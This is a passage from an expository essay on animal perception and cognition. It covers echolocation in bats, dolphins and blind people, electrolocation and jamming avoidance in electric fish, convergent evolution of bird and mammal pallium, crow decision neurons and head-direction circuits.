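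No comparable recordings exist for toothed whales. Biologists know about the functions of the whale cortex mostly from invasive experiments done decades ago, which few people would now repeat. Even the location of the primary auditory cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the ears, is disputed. The old electrode recordings placed it near the top of the brain, next to the visual cortex.

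Berns, Cook and colleagues (2015) traced nerve fibres in two preserved dolphin brains by scanning the movement of water in the tissue (*Diffusion tensor imaging of dolphin brains reveals direct auditory pathway*). The main auditory pathway led to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, where most land mammals have their auditory cortex. Flem and colleagues found the same pathway in a third species of dolphin and in a sei whale, a baleen whale. The electrodes may have missed this deep area and recorded from a later stage of processing.

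Below the cortex, the auditory pathway in cetaceans passes through much the same stations as in other mammals, according to *Neuroanatomy of the Cetacean Sensory Systems*, but some are much larger. By different estimates, the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, is 12 to 40 times larger in dolphins than in humans.

Flem and colleagues also traced fibres between the inferior colliculus and the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In all three dolphins, the connection between the left colliculus and the right cerebellum was about two to four times as strong as the one between the right colliculus and the left cerebellum. In the sei whale, the imbalance was reversed. The researchers suggest that the dolphins' stronger connection helps them control clicks from the right phonic lips. This is plausible, but they studied only one sei whale, and tracing fibres in a dead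 brain cannot show which way the signals travelled or what they did.

Nobody knows whether dolphins have neurons that respond to particular echo delays, as bats do. They must measure delay somehow, since they adjust the timing of their clicks to the distance of a target, but any claim about whether bats and whales use the same neural mechanism is still a guess.

### Whether bats hear objects

Nagel asked what sonar is like for the bat. Experimenters can more easily find out whether the bat perceives objects or just learns to tell sounds apart.

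In *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations*, Japanese house bats learned to approach one target and then had to choose between it and another. Three bats always distinguished it from a version with its back half removed. With one other target they scored 55.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Five bats also had to distinguish it from a target with the same shape but a different texture. They averaged 68 per cent over 15 trials each, though two reached 93 and 80 per cent. These results show that bats can hear fine differences, but the bats could have learned each target simply as a sound.

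In *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues (2007) made this explanation less likely by changing the size of virtual objects. A computer picked up the bat's call and played back the echoes that an object with 12 reflecting parts would produce. A larger object returns a louder echo, which also lasts longer because the object's parts are further apart.

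Three bats learned to tell two such objects apart, and then heard versions of them scaled to between two thirds and one and a half times the original size. Over 4,500 trials, one bat reliably classified all eight new versions, the second six and the third only three. A program that compared the sounds as a bat's ear would encode them could not classify the new versions reliably, so the bats were probably not just choosing the most similar sound. In the auditory cortex of anaesthetised bats, 14 of 109 recorded units responded best when loudness and length changed together, as they would for a real object. Only one unit did so for both objects, so it is unclear whether these cells represent shape in general.

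Recognising a shape at different sizes differs from perceiving an object's actual size. *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar* (Heinrich and Wiegrebe, 2013) reports a direct test of size constancy. Bats learned to choose a virtual object whose echoes spanned 23 degrees over one whose echoes spanned 34 degrees, both 204 cm away. These angles correspond to widths of about 83 cm and 125 cm. The researchers then moved the 23-degree object further away and the 34-degree object closer, keeping the angles the same, until the 23-degree object was almost twice as wide as the other.

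All three bats kept choosing the smaller angle, whereas a bat with size constancy should have changed its choice. A control experiment confirmed that the bats could hear differences in distance, so they had information about both angle and distance but did not combine the two.

This is the clearest evidence against crediting bats with mind-like perception, but it isn't conclusive. In training, the correct object had both the smaller angle and the smaller width, so the bats may have learned to use the angle even if they could also perceive width. Heinrich and Wiegrebe suggest that bats might need to be familiar with an object to judge its size, or that they judge size by sight at longer distances.

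### Dolphins that match echoes to sights

Dolphins have passed cross-modal tests like the one for bumblebees, recognising by eye something they knew only by echo.

At the psychologist Louis Herman's laboratory in Hawaii, a dolphin used echolocation to inspect objects made of plastic pipe behind an opaque screen that let sound through. She then chose between objects held in the air, where dolphin echolocation doesn't work. She matched 16 shapes, in eight pairs, from echo to sight and from sight to echo, without having to learn the connection first. But in later tests with four pairs that she had not yet explored by sight or echolocation, she did better than chance on only two.

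A male called Toby provided stronger evidence, because his trainers sometimes rewarded him for choosing an object that did not match. Harley and DeLong describe how Toby worked with 18 sets of three junk objects. In six of the sets, the trainers rewarded him for pairing two different objects. For example, after inspecting a corkscrew by echo, he would get a fish for choosing a pumpkin by sight. If he had been learning arbitrary links between sounds and sights, he should have learned these pairings as easily as any others. Instead he chose the identical object in 498 of 672 trials (74 per cent) and the rewarded one in 90 (13 per cent).

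Toby must therefore have perceived something about the objects that both senses could detect, but it is less clear what. Herman and colleagues thought that dolphins form something like an image of the whole shape from echoes. Harley and DeLong are more cautious, because with only two or three choices a dolphin could succeed by noticing one sharp angle, or that most of the material was at one end. The experiments with bees that recognised cubes and spheres have the same difficulty. To settle the question, Harley and DeLong suggest keeping an object's shape the same while changing its size or material.

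Echoes are also an awkward source for an image. A dolphin receives perhaps 50 of them a second, one after another, and echoes from different sides of one object can differ more than echoes from different objects. Dolphins seem to cope by combining several echoes. One blindfolded male, Rake, picked the matching object out of three with 94.5 per cent accuracy, and clicked most at the object he was most likely to get wrong. (Engineers have tested a sonar modelled on the dolphin's with objects from a similar matching task.)

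### Finding the way home by echo

A bat's calls reach only a short way ahead, so it was unclear whether bats could navigate over kilometres by echolocation. *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024) reports an experiment on wild Kuhl's pipistrelles, which weigh about six grams. According to the Max Planck Society's *Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation* (2024), Aya Goldshtein and colleagues caught 76 bats near their roosts in Israel's Hula Valley and released them up to three kilometres away, within their home range. They tracked the bats with radio tags and interfered with some bats' sight, smell and magnetic sense.

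Ninety-five per cent of the bats that had only echolocation got home within minutes. They usually wandered at first, then turned and flew straight towards the roost, as if they had worked out where they were. A computer model of the valley showed that they kept close to features that return complex echoes, which they could use to tell a tree from a road, for instance. They navigated better when they could see.

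The researchers conclude that the bats have a mental map based on sound. The experiment shows at least that they remember places by their echoes and can use those memories to navigate from an unexpected starting point. It is harder to rule out that they recognised a familiar landmark and followed a known route from there. Either way, the bats must use echoes to represent something more lasting than the obstacle ahead.

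Memory can also mislead bats. In *Spatiotemporal patterning of acoustic gaze in echolocating bats navigating gaps in clutter* (Tuninetti, Ming and colleagues, 2021), four big brown bats flew through narrow corridors with sharp turns. All four mastered a right turn, but two repeatedly failed a left one. These two called rapidly enough to detect the left turn, but did not point their sonar beam to the left or update the layout they had learned.

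### People who echolocate

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. DeLong (2007) cites experiments from the 1960s in which blind people and blindfolded sighted people judged the distance, shape, size and texture of objects by echo. Tongue clicks are far lower in pitch than a bat's clicks. At 3 kHz, a typical frequency for a mouth click, the wavelength is about 11 cm, so small details are hard to detect. Experts can still identify flat shapes by moving their heads as they click, according to *Effectiveness of time-varying echo information for target geometry identification*.

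*Object recognition via echoes* notes that blind echolocators get round obstacles faster than other blind people and show size constancy. Humans have no specialised organ for echolocation, yet they show size constancy where Heinrich and Wiegrebe's bats did not. One possible reason is that people already know a great deal about the sizes of things from touch and sometimes from earlier sight.

In 2011 Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale scanned the brains of two blind men, both expert echolocators, while the men listened to recordings of clicks. Recordings that included echoes activated the primary visual cortex more than matched recordings without them. The auditory cortex showed no such difference, and neither did the visual cortex of two sighted men who heard the same recordings.

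Two people are a very small sample, and a scan cannot show that the visual cortex is necessary for the skill. But humans did not evolve to echolocate, so if these men did use their visual cortex for it, that part of the brain acquired this function within their lifetimes.

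## Electrolocation in African and South American fish

Biologists have recorded brain activity in both groups of weakly electric fish, the mormyroids of Africa and the gymnotiforms of South America, so they can compare these groups more closely than they can compare bats with toothed whales.

### How a fish produces a field

An electric organ is a stack of many cells that all face the same way. When they fire together, their small voltages add up like those of the cells in a battery. (According to Caputi's *Living life with an electric touch*, the electric eel's organ inspired the first electric battery.) The organ develops from nerve cells in one South American family and from muscle in the others.

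During the main part of a discharge, the fish's head is positive and its tail negative, so current flows through the water from head to tail. In many species the direction then reverses. Pulse fish discharge in short bursts with gaps between them. Wave fish discharge continuously at a steady frequency, which varies by species from under 50 to over 2,000 cycles a second.

Salt water would short-circuit such a weak source. Benda (2020), in *The Physics of Electrosensory Worlds*, estimates that an organ producing 1 millivolt in a tropical stream would produce only about 1 microvolt in the sea. This is a major reason the ability of a fish to sense objects with its own electric field evolved only in tropical fresh water.

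### Electric images

Receptors all over the fish's skin measure the voltage across it. An object that conducts better than water draws current towards itself and increases the current through the nearest patch of skin, while a stone diverts current away and reduces it. Biologists call the resulting pattern of changes on the skin an electric image. It has a central peak opposite the object and a weaker rim where the change goes the other way.

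For a small ball of radius *R*, the size of the change is proportional to *R*³*χ*, where:

*χ* = (*s* − 1) / (*s* + 2)

Here *s* is the ball's conductivity divided by the water's. For metal, *s* is very large and *χ* is close to 1. For plastic, *s* is close to 0 and *χ* is close to −1/2, so a plastic ball changes the current about half as much as a metal one, in the opposite direction. If the ball conducts exactly as well as the water, *χ* is 0 and the fish cannot sense it electrically. Experimenters use this to make objects that fish can see but cannot sense electrically, by casting them in a jelly that conducts as well as the water.

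Animals and plants also store electric charge, which alters the shape of the discharge as well as its strength. The elephantnose fish (*Gnathonemus petersii*), an African pulse fish, has two types of receptor that between them register both changes. Researchers call the combination "electric colour". Gottwald (2018) notes that the signals become ambiguous when an object's size, distance or position varies, and that the combination may resolve this. According to Benda, the ratio of the change in shape to the change in strength is the same for a given kind of object at any size or distance. A fish that used this ratio could recognise an insect larva both close up and further away, which would be a form of perceptual constancy.

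### Distance from blur

A bat can time an echo, but an electric field spreads almost instantly, so the fish has no delay to measure. Nothing focuses the field either, and Benda compares the fish's skin to a large retina without a lens.

The strength of the image is a poor guide to distance, because a strong image could come from a large object or a near one. Close to the fish, the image's peak falls with roughly the fourth power of distance. A ball twice as wide produces a peak eight times as high, but moving it about 1.7 times as far away returns the peak to its original height.

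The image also blurs with distance, which is more useful. Its width grows in proportion to the distance *D*. If the peak is *A*, the change at a position *x* along the skin is roughly *A* × *g*(*x*/*D*), where *g* is a fixed curve. The steepest slope of the image is then proportional to *A*/*D*. Dividing the slope by the peak cancels *A*, and with it the effects of the ball's size and material, leaving a number proportional to 1/*D*.

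Suppose, for example, that a ball changes the current by 0.8 per cent at the peak of its image:

| Ball | Peak | Steepest slope | Slope divided by peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 0.4% per cm | 0.5 per cm |
| Twice as wide, same distance | 6.4% | 3.2% per cm | 0.5 per cm |
| Original size, twice as far | 0.05% | 0.0125% per cm | 0.25 per cm |

Science in the Classroom's *Zap! Electrolocation in electric fish*, an annotated research paper, describes simulations of a South American fish that support this. The relative width of the image grew as a metal sphere's distance from the skin increased from 1.2 to 4.2 cm, but was the same for spheres of four different sizes at one distance.

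The method is less reliable for other shapes. At close range, a cube produces a steeper image than a sphere of the same size, so the cube should seem nearer. *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii* (Schwarz and von der Emde, 2001) reports that fish trained to choose objects by distance made such mistakes, but learned to compensate with further training.

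The mistakes are good evidence that the fish judge distance from the slope and the peak, since a fish using another method would have no obvious reason to misjudge cubes in this way. They also fit Burge's idea that perception, unlike mere registration, can be mistaken. The fish misjudges the cube's distance, much as people misjudge height in an Ames room, because a normally reliable method fails in unusual conditions.

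### Recognising shapes

Blur makes shape harder to detect than distance. Benda notes that a cube and a sphere of similar size produce almost the same image when they are more than about twice their own width away.

In one experiment, researchers trained eight elephantnose fish to choose between two gates, each with an object half a centimetre behind it. A fish that swam through the correct gate got a worm. All eight learned to choose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time. Two had learned to choose a metal pyramid over a metal cube, and they still did so when the researchers hid both objects inside identical blocks of opaque, electrically matched jelly, so they cannot have relied on sight or touch.

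But the pyramid had only a third of the cube's volume, and further tests showed that the fish tended to choose the smaller object. The researchers then replaced the solid objects with wire outlines, which have almost no volume. Both fish still preferred the pyramid. The two fish chose it about 81 and 72 per cent of the time when the upright wires were incomplete, but close to chance when the horizontal wires were incomplete as well. However, a complete wire pyramid contains about a quarter less wire than a wire cube of the same height and base, so the fish may still have been choosing the object with less metal.

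The best evidence for shape recognition comes from two other fish, which learned to tell a metal T from a metal C of almost the same volume. They needed 19 and 24 days of training, whereas the fish trained with the pyramid and cube needed 7 and 4.

Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023), in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, found that elephantnose fish use their own movements to tell shapes apart. As Scientific American explains, a fish that wiggles in front of an object receives a series of slightly different images, which together give it more information than any single image. Dolphins similarly seem to combine several echoes from the same object.

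### Matching the electric sense to sight

Elephantnose fish also have eyes, though their eyes can resolve only about 3 degrees. In *Cross-modal object recognition and dynamic weighting of sensory inputs in a fish*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and colleagues (2016) trained the fish to recognise an object with one sense and then tested them with the other.

University of Bonn's *Small brain* (2016) describes how ten elephantnose fish learned to swim towards either a sphere or a cuboid for a reward of insect larvae. In total darkness they could use only their electric sense, and when the objects matched the water electrically, they could use only sight. Fish that had learned an object by sight also recognised it electrically, although they had never sensed it that way before. Earlier evidence of this ability came mainly from mammals, which process such information in the cerebral cortex, a structure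 elephantnose fish don't have.

*The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation* reports that the objects had identical volumes, so the fish could not have succeeded by choosing the smaller one. They might still have transferred a single feature, such as a flat side, a problem shared by the experiments on bumblebees and dolphins.

The experiments also showed that the fish followed their electric sense within about 2 cm and relied mostly on their eyes further away. Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) followed this up with 18 fish in *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*. Five fish using both senses learned to distinguish two shapes in an average of 12.5 days, while five using only sight took 31.5. Fish trained with both senses later had more trouble telling apart jelly objects that they could see but not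 detect electrically.

This result bears on whether the fish perceives a single scene. Two senses can conflict only if the brain treats their signals as coming from the same place, and here the absence of an electrical signal interfered with the fish's vision. A simpler explanation is that the brain ignores vision at close range, whatever the object. However, the optic tectum, a part of the fish's midbrain, maps both senses together, so the brain could combine them there.

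### Two fish at 400 and 404 hertz

When two wave fish with similar frequencies meet, their electric fields add together, and the combined field slowly grows stronger and weaker. Objects cause similarly slow changes as a fish swims past them, so both fish become worse at detecting objects. Each fish then shifts its frequency away from the other's, a behaviour called the jamming avoidance response. If two fish at 400 and 404 hertz (cycles a second) move to 390 and 410, the combined field fluctuates 20 times a second instead of four, and the brain can filter out the faster fluctuation.

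The hard part is knowing which way to shift its frequency. Suppose the fish's own frequency is 400 hertz and the neighbour's signal, at 404 hertz, is a tenth as strong as its own at the skin. Four times a second the two waves line up, and the combined signal is 10 per cent stronger than the fish's own. Half a beat later they oppose each other, and it is 10 per cent weaker.

The neighbour's signal also changes the timing of the mixture. Each peak arrives earlier when the neighbour's wave is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the fish's own, and later when it is a quarter of a cycle behind. The largest shift is about 0.1 radians out of the 2π in a full cycle. At 400 hertz a cycle lasts 2,500 microseconds, so the peaks arrive up to about 40 microseconds early or late.

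If *d* is the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own, and *t* is the time in seconds since the waves last lined up, then approximately:

- strength = 1 + 0.1 cos(2π*dt*)
- microseconds early = 40 sin(2π*dt*)

Changing the sign of *d* leaves the cosine as it was but reverses the sine. A neighbour at 396 hertz therefore produces the same changes in strength as one at 404, but the opposite changes in timing:

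| Time | Strength in both cases | Timing with neighbour at 404 Hz | Timing with neighbour at 396 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 110% | On time | On time |
| 62.5 ms | 100%, falling | 40 µs early | 40 µs late |
| 125 ms | 90% | On time | On time |
| 187.5 ms | 100%, rising | 40 µs late | 40 µs early |

The fish needs both the change in timing and the change in strength to determine which way to shift its frequency. If the signal runs late while it is getting stronger, the neighbour's frequency is higher and the fish should lower its own. If the signal runs early while it is getting stronger, the neighbour's frequency is lower and the fish should raise its own.

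### Why the fish compares parts of its body

The fish detects that a signal is late by comparing signals from different parts of its skin, which works because the neighbour's field affects some parts more than others. It doesn't use the more obvious reference, the command from its brain that triggers each of its own discharges.

Suppose the neighbour's signal is a tenth as strong as the fish's own at the head but only a fiftieth as strong at the tail. When the signal at the head is 40 microseconds late, the signal at the tail is 8 microseconds late, so the head lags the tail by 32 microseconds. If the neighbour's signal were equally strong everywhere, both would be late by the same amount and the fish could learn nothing by comparing them.

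The fish doesn't know in advance which part of its body gives the better reference. If it used the head as the reference for the tail, the signal at the tail would seem 32 microseconds early while getting stronger, which would suggest the wrong direction. But the signal's strength varies by only 2 per cent at the tail, compared with 10 per cent at the head. If the brain adds up the results from the whole body and gives more weight to larger variations, it gets the right direction. The annotated paper from Science in the Classroom reports that the fish's performance improves with the area of skin involved, as we would expect if the brain adds up many comparisons.

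### One algorithm in two places

*Gymnarchus* is the only African wave fish, and it has a jamming avoidance response much like that of the South American *Eigenmannia*. Nishikawa (2002), in *Evolutionary Convergence in Nervous Systems*, states that the common ancestor of the two groups had no electric organ and that the response evolved separately in each. Yet the two fish use the same algorithm. They track the strength and timing of the mixed signals at each point on the skin, compare timing between points, and combine the results from the whole body.

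*Eigenmannia* compares timing in the torus semicircularis, a layered midbrain structure, while *Gymnarchus* compares it one stage earlier, in the hindbrain region that first receives signals from the electroreceptors. In Marr's terms, the problem and the algorithm are the same, but the hardware is arranged differently.

Related species in South America differ too:

| Fish | Continent | Response to a neighbour's similar frequency |
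|---|---|---|
| *Gymnarchus* | Africa | Shifts up or down, away from the neighbour |
| *Eigenmannia* | South America | Shifts up or down, away from the neighbour |
| *Apteronotus* | South America | Only shifts up |
| *Sternopygus* | South America | Does not shift |

*Sternopygus* helps explain how the algorithm could have evolved. These fish tend to follow the tube they hide in when it moves. Researchers moved the tube after playing a signal either higher or lower than the fish's own frequency, and the fish learned to move in response to the signal alone. So they could tell higher from lower even though they have no jamming avoidance response, and their midbrains contain cells that respond to the difference. The ability probably came first, perhaps for detecting objects or recognising other fish, and *Eigenmannia* later used it to avoid jamming.

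This might also be why the African and South American fish evolved such a complicated method. Any fish that locates objects with a continuous field needs to measure the field's strength and timing, so both lineages may have had these abilities to build on. Nishikawa gives more weight to the physics of the task, which could allow few workable methods.

It is less clear how different the two mechanisms are. Kawasaki (2023), in *Time-Comparator Neural Circuits of Gymnotiform Electric Fishes*, reports that even distantly related electric fish share many features of the system that detects microsecond differences in timing, but that the structures that make the comparison differ in appearance and location. It would be odd to call two circuits different realisers if they worked identically and differed only in where they were in the brain.

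The mechanisms are much more alike at the step where the fish cancels changes in the field that it causes itself. It must do this because bending its tail can change the field near its head by a few per cent, whereas a small object usually changes it by less than 1 per cent. Skates, African mormyrids and *Apteronotus* evolved their electrosensory systems separately, but all three cancel these changes through a similar kind of learning at the connections between sensory cells and fibres linked to the cerebellum.

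### Keeley's argument

In *Shocking Lessons from Electric Fish*, a philosophical study of the jamming avoidance response, Keeley (2000) accepts that this is a real case of multiple realisation. Keeley disputes Fodor's conclusion from such cases that psychology is autonomous from sciences of structure such as neurobiology.

Keeley argues that the reasoning is either circular or self-undermining. Its premise is the fact that one function has several mechanisms. To establish this, we have to know that the function is the same and that the mechanisms differ, and we learn the second from neurobiology. If we use psychology and neurobiology together to establish the premise, we have already relied on the interaction that the conclusion denies. If we insist that psychology can identify its kinds without neurobiology, we have assumed its autonomy from the start.

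The history of the research supports Keeley. Biologists spent years working out a detailed algorithm in *Eigenmannia* by combining behavioural tests with brain recordings. They then knew what to look for in *Gymnarchus*, and a behavioural study identified the same algorithm there in 1993. Later recordings showed that *Gymnarchus* compares timing in the hindbrain. Biologists needed the behavioural work to discover that the two fish share an algorithm, and the recordings to discover that they carry it out in different parts of the brain.

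Fodor can reply, however, that needing neurobiology to discover that a function has two mechanisms doesn't mean the function can be reduced to either. The rule that a fish should lower its frequency if its signal runs late while getting stronger applies to both *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia*, and a description of the midbrain circuit in one would leave out the other. Keeley's argument is strong against the idea that psychologists can ignore the brain but much weaker against Fodor's claim that the kinds of psychology don't match the kinds of physics.

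Keeley also uses *Sternopygus* to argue that neurobiology can help correct our account of what a function is, as well as identify what carries it out. If biologists had looked only at whether the fish shift their frequency, they would have concluded that *Sternopygus* lacks the relevant ability. The training experiment and the brain recordings showed that it can make the discrimination and lacks only the connection to the response.

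### Whether the response is cognition

A case like this matters less to a debate about minds if the behaviour isn't mental. *What does it feel like to be an electroreceptive fish?* (Kramer, 2017) describes *Eigenmannia* as carrying out a "sophisticated analysis" of the mixed signal to work out the size and direction of the frequency difference. The fish compares information and chooses between two responses, so its behaviour meets a loose definition of cognition.

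But a fixed circuit could produce the whole response. Engineers could build a radio transmitter that shifted its frequency away from a nearby station's by the same rule, and few people would call that thinking. The response also doesn't require the fish to represent its neighbour as an object with a position, a size or any lasting properties. The case for cognition is stronger in *Sternopygus*, which learned to use the same discrimination for a new purpose, but this is still far from mind-like perception.

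The jamming avoidance response, which may not be a mental ability at all, has been compared in detail across the two lineages. The shape and cross-modal experiments come much closer to mind-like perception, but they all used the elephantnose fish, from the African group. To compare perception across the lineages in similar detail, researchers would have to run the same tests of shape, distance and cross-modal recognition on South American fish, and then find out whether the two groups' brains recognise objects in the same way.

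## Cognition in brains that are built differently

An animal that perceives objects at a distance can respond to things it has not yet reached, but it then has to know which way it is facing and how far it has moved. It also has to remember objects that have gone out of view, decide whether a new object is of a familiar kind, and choose between alternatives.

Even judging distance can depend on keeping track of one's own movements. Suppose a bee flies forwards at 1 metre a second. A flower half a metre to one side sweeps across its view at about 115 degrees a second, and a tree 10 metres to the side at about 6 degrees a second. The tree is 20 times as far away and crosses the view 20 times as slowly, so the bee can use these speeds to compare their distances. But if the bee is also turning in a way that adds 50 degrees a second to both speeds, they become about 165 and 56, and the tree will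 seem only three times as far away as the flower unless the bee allows for the turn.

Small errors in direction also matter over longer journeys. A bee that flies 100 metres towards its hive with an error of 5 degrees will end up almost 9 metres to one side of it.

### Layered cortex and clustered nuclei

The pallium is the upper and outer part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of nerve cells in six layers. In birds, most of its cells form clusters called nuclei. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* lists abilities found in birds, including making tools and anticipating the future. These abilities changed biologists' earlier view that birds must lack the finer mental skills of mammals because they have no layered cortex.

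The two kinds of pallium process visual signals in a similar order. In birds, much of this processing happens in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large bulge inside the forebrain that reptiles also have.

| Job of the neurons | Mammal | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Receive signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 of the cortex | Entopallium |
| Combine information | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium |
| Send signals out of the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium |

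All these neurons excite other cells with glutamate, and the matching cells in birds and mammals share some active genes and electrical properties. Some biologists have concluded that birds and mammals inherited the circuit from their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. Others think it evolved separately, because the ridge in birds and the cortex in mammals grow from different parts of the embryo's brain.

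Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. To work out when each neuron formed, they injected chick embryos with a substance that dividing cells take up. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus formed first, whereas in the mouse, other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse join the circuit and combine information. In the part of the chick's ridge that the researchers studied, the last neurons to form lie to one side and are not part of the circuit.

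The chick's second visual circuit, in a region called the hyperpallium, formed in yet another order. One of the gecko's circuits formed in the same order as the mouse's, and another in the same order as the circuit in the chick's ridge. The researchers concluded that the circuits in birds and mammals had converged.

This argument assumes that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way. Development can change while the adult structure stays much the same, so a different order of formation does not settle the question by itself. The evidence from different regions of the embryo is stronger, because mammals also have the region that produces the bird's ridge, but in mammals it mostly forms part of the amygdala and the cortex that processes smell.

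Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types with the other animals. Their excitatory neurons are similar in the hippocampus but have diverged in most other parts of the pallium. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found the same contrast between inhibitory and excitatory neurons.

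Zaremba and colleagues also found that the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which lie in different parts of the bird's pallium, become more alike in their gene expression late in development. This weakens the older argument for inheritance, because regions in a bird and a mouse could come to resemble each other in the same way.

However, the forebrain as a whole did not evolve twice. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* reports that turtles and geckos share several divisions of the pallium, including the ridge, and that their common ancestor with mammals probably had these divisions too. The inhibitory neurons also seem to be inherited. On present evidence, the excitatory neurons and the way they form circuits are the main parts that evolved separately, though according to *Evolutionarily informed gene sets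 reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, the wider dispute over which forebrain regions correspond is still unresolved.

The contrast between layers and clusters is also less sharp than it looks. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that fibres in the sensory parts of the bird pallium run in horizontal layers and vertical columns, somewhat like those in the neocortex. Layers may not be essential in mammals either. Reeler mice have a mutation that scrambles their cortical layers, yet many cells in their visual cortex still respond to edges at particular angles.

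### A crow's judgement about a faint square

The nidopallium caudolaterale, near the back of a bird's pallium, lacks this cortex-like pattern of fibres, but it is the bird's equivalent of the prefrontal cortex, which helps mammals keep information in mind and choose what to do. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, recorded from single neurons in this area while two carrion crows judged whether they had seen something.

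In the task described in *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021), a grey square appeared in half of the trials. Some squares were easy to see, and others were so faint that the crows detected them only about half the time. After a 2.5-second delay, a red or blue signal appeared. The crow had to respond only to red if there had been a square, and only to blue if there hadn't. During the delay, the crow could decide whether it had seen a square, but it couldn't prepare a movement because it didn't know which colour was coming.

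Of the 488 neurons, 262 responded selectively during the task. Some fired when the square appeared, and their activity depended on how bright it was. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity predicted what the crow would report. Their activity after the same faint square differed depending on whether the crow went on to report it. They also fired when a crow reported a square that had not been there.

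The experiment is good evidence that the crow's brain forms a judgement and holds it until the crow can act on it, though two crows are a small sample. Researchers had earlier used the same procedure with monkeys, so the comparison with the prefrontal cortex is fairly direct.

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert also argued that the later activity is a marker of consciousness. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the crows reported a decision about the square, not what seeing it was like. Any animal judging an unclear signal will sometimes respond differently to the same signal, and something in its brain must differ when it does. Gutfreund accepts that the neurons represent the crow's judgement, which is enough to show that the bird performs this kind of cognition without a layered cortex.

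### A ring of neurons that keeps track of direction

Flies and mammals are much more distantly related than crows and monkeys are, but both have neurons that act as a compass. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fruit fly's brain. The fly walked on a floating ball with its head fixed under a microscope, and a display around it moved as it turned. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and this "bump" of activity moved round as the fly turned. The bump kept tracking the fly's turns in the dark, though less accurately, and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

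A bump of activity can persist without any input from the eyes if the active neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest of the ring. Other neurons move the bump by receiving a copy of it and sending it back to the ring slightly further round. One group shifts it clockwise and another anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active than the other, and the bump moves in that group's direction.

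A simplified ring of eight cells, one for each main compass direction, shows how this works. Each cell is active if its total input is above zero. An active cell adds 2 to its own input and to that of each of its two neighbours, and subtracts 2 from the input of every other cell. When the animal turns right, each active cell also adds 3 to the input of the next cell clockwise. Suppose the animal is facing north, and the cells for north-west, north and north-east are active.

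| Cell | Input while still | Input at first step of a right turn | Input at second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| North | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| North-east | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| East | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| South-east | −6 | −6 | −1 |

The other three cells stay below zero throughout. While the animal is still, the north-west, north and north-east cells remain active. At the first step of the turn, the east cell joins them, and at the second the north-west cell drops out. The bump is now centred on north-east and will stay there if the animal stops turning.

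Real neurons have graded responses, but in 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues found that the fly's ring behaves much like this. When they used light to activate neurons at a new place on the ring, a bump formed there and the old one disappeared.

In mammals, the compass consists of head direction cells. James Ranck discovered them in rats in the 1980s, and in 1990 Ranck, Jeffrey Taube and Robert Muller described them in detail. Each cell fires most when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. If experimenters rotate a prominent landmark, the cells' preferred directions rotate with it, all by about the same amount.

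Mammals have no visible ring, and neighbouring cells can have quite different preferred directions, so researchers found the ring by looking at which cells are active together. Directions form a circle, so any accurate record of an awake animal's direction will look like a ring, however the cells are connected. But in 2015 Adrien Peyrache and colleagues reported that mouse cells with similar preferred directions still fired together during sleep, when there was no direction to track, which suggests that the connections between the cells maintain the pattern.

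The wiring seems to differ, although biologists know much less about it in mammals. The fly's ring depends partly on neurons that excite one another. The mammal's signal probably arises in a loop between a mostly inhibitory area of the brainstem and an area near the base of the brain, then travels through the thalamus to the cortex. Mammals also detect turns largely with the balance organs of the inner ear, which flies don't have.

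The contrast between insects and vertebrates is less clear in zebrafish. In 2023 Luigi Petrucco and colleagues described neurons in the hindbrain of young zebrafish that are arranged in order of the heading they represent, as in the fly, and that hold a bump of activity in place by inhibiting one another.

In Marr's terms, flies and vertebrates solve the same problem with a similar algorithm and different hardware. Artificial networks trained to track direction can develop similar rings. It is less certain that the algorithm evolved separately in flies and vertebrates. In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that the part of the insect brain containing the ring shares an ancient origin with the vertebrate basal ganglia, which help select movements. But the mammal's direction signal arises mainly outside the basal ganglia, so the compass could have evolved separately even if they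 are right.

### Whether bees learn sameness

In 2001 Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang and colleagues tested whether honeybees could learn the relation of sameness between two things. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample colour, such as blue, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. The arm that matched the sample held sugar solution. After about 60 visits, the bees chose correctly roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

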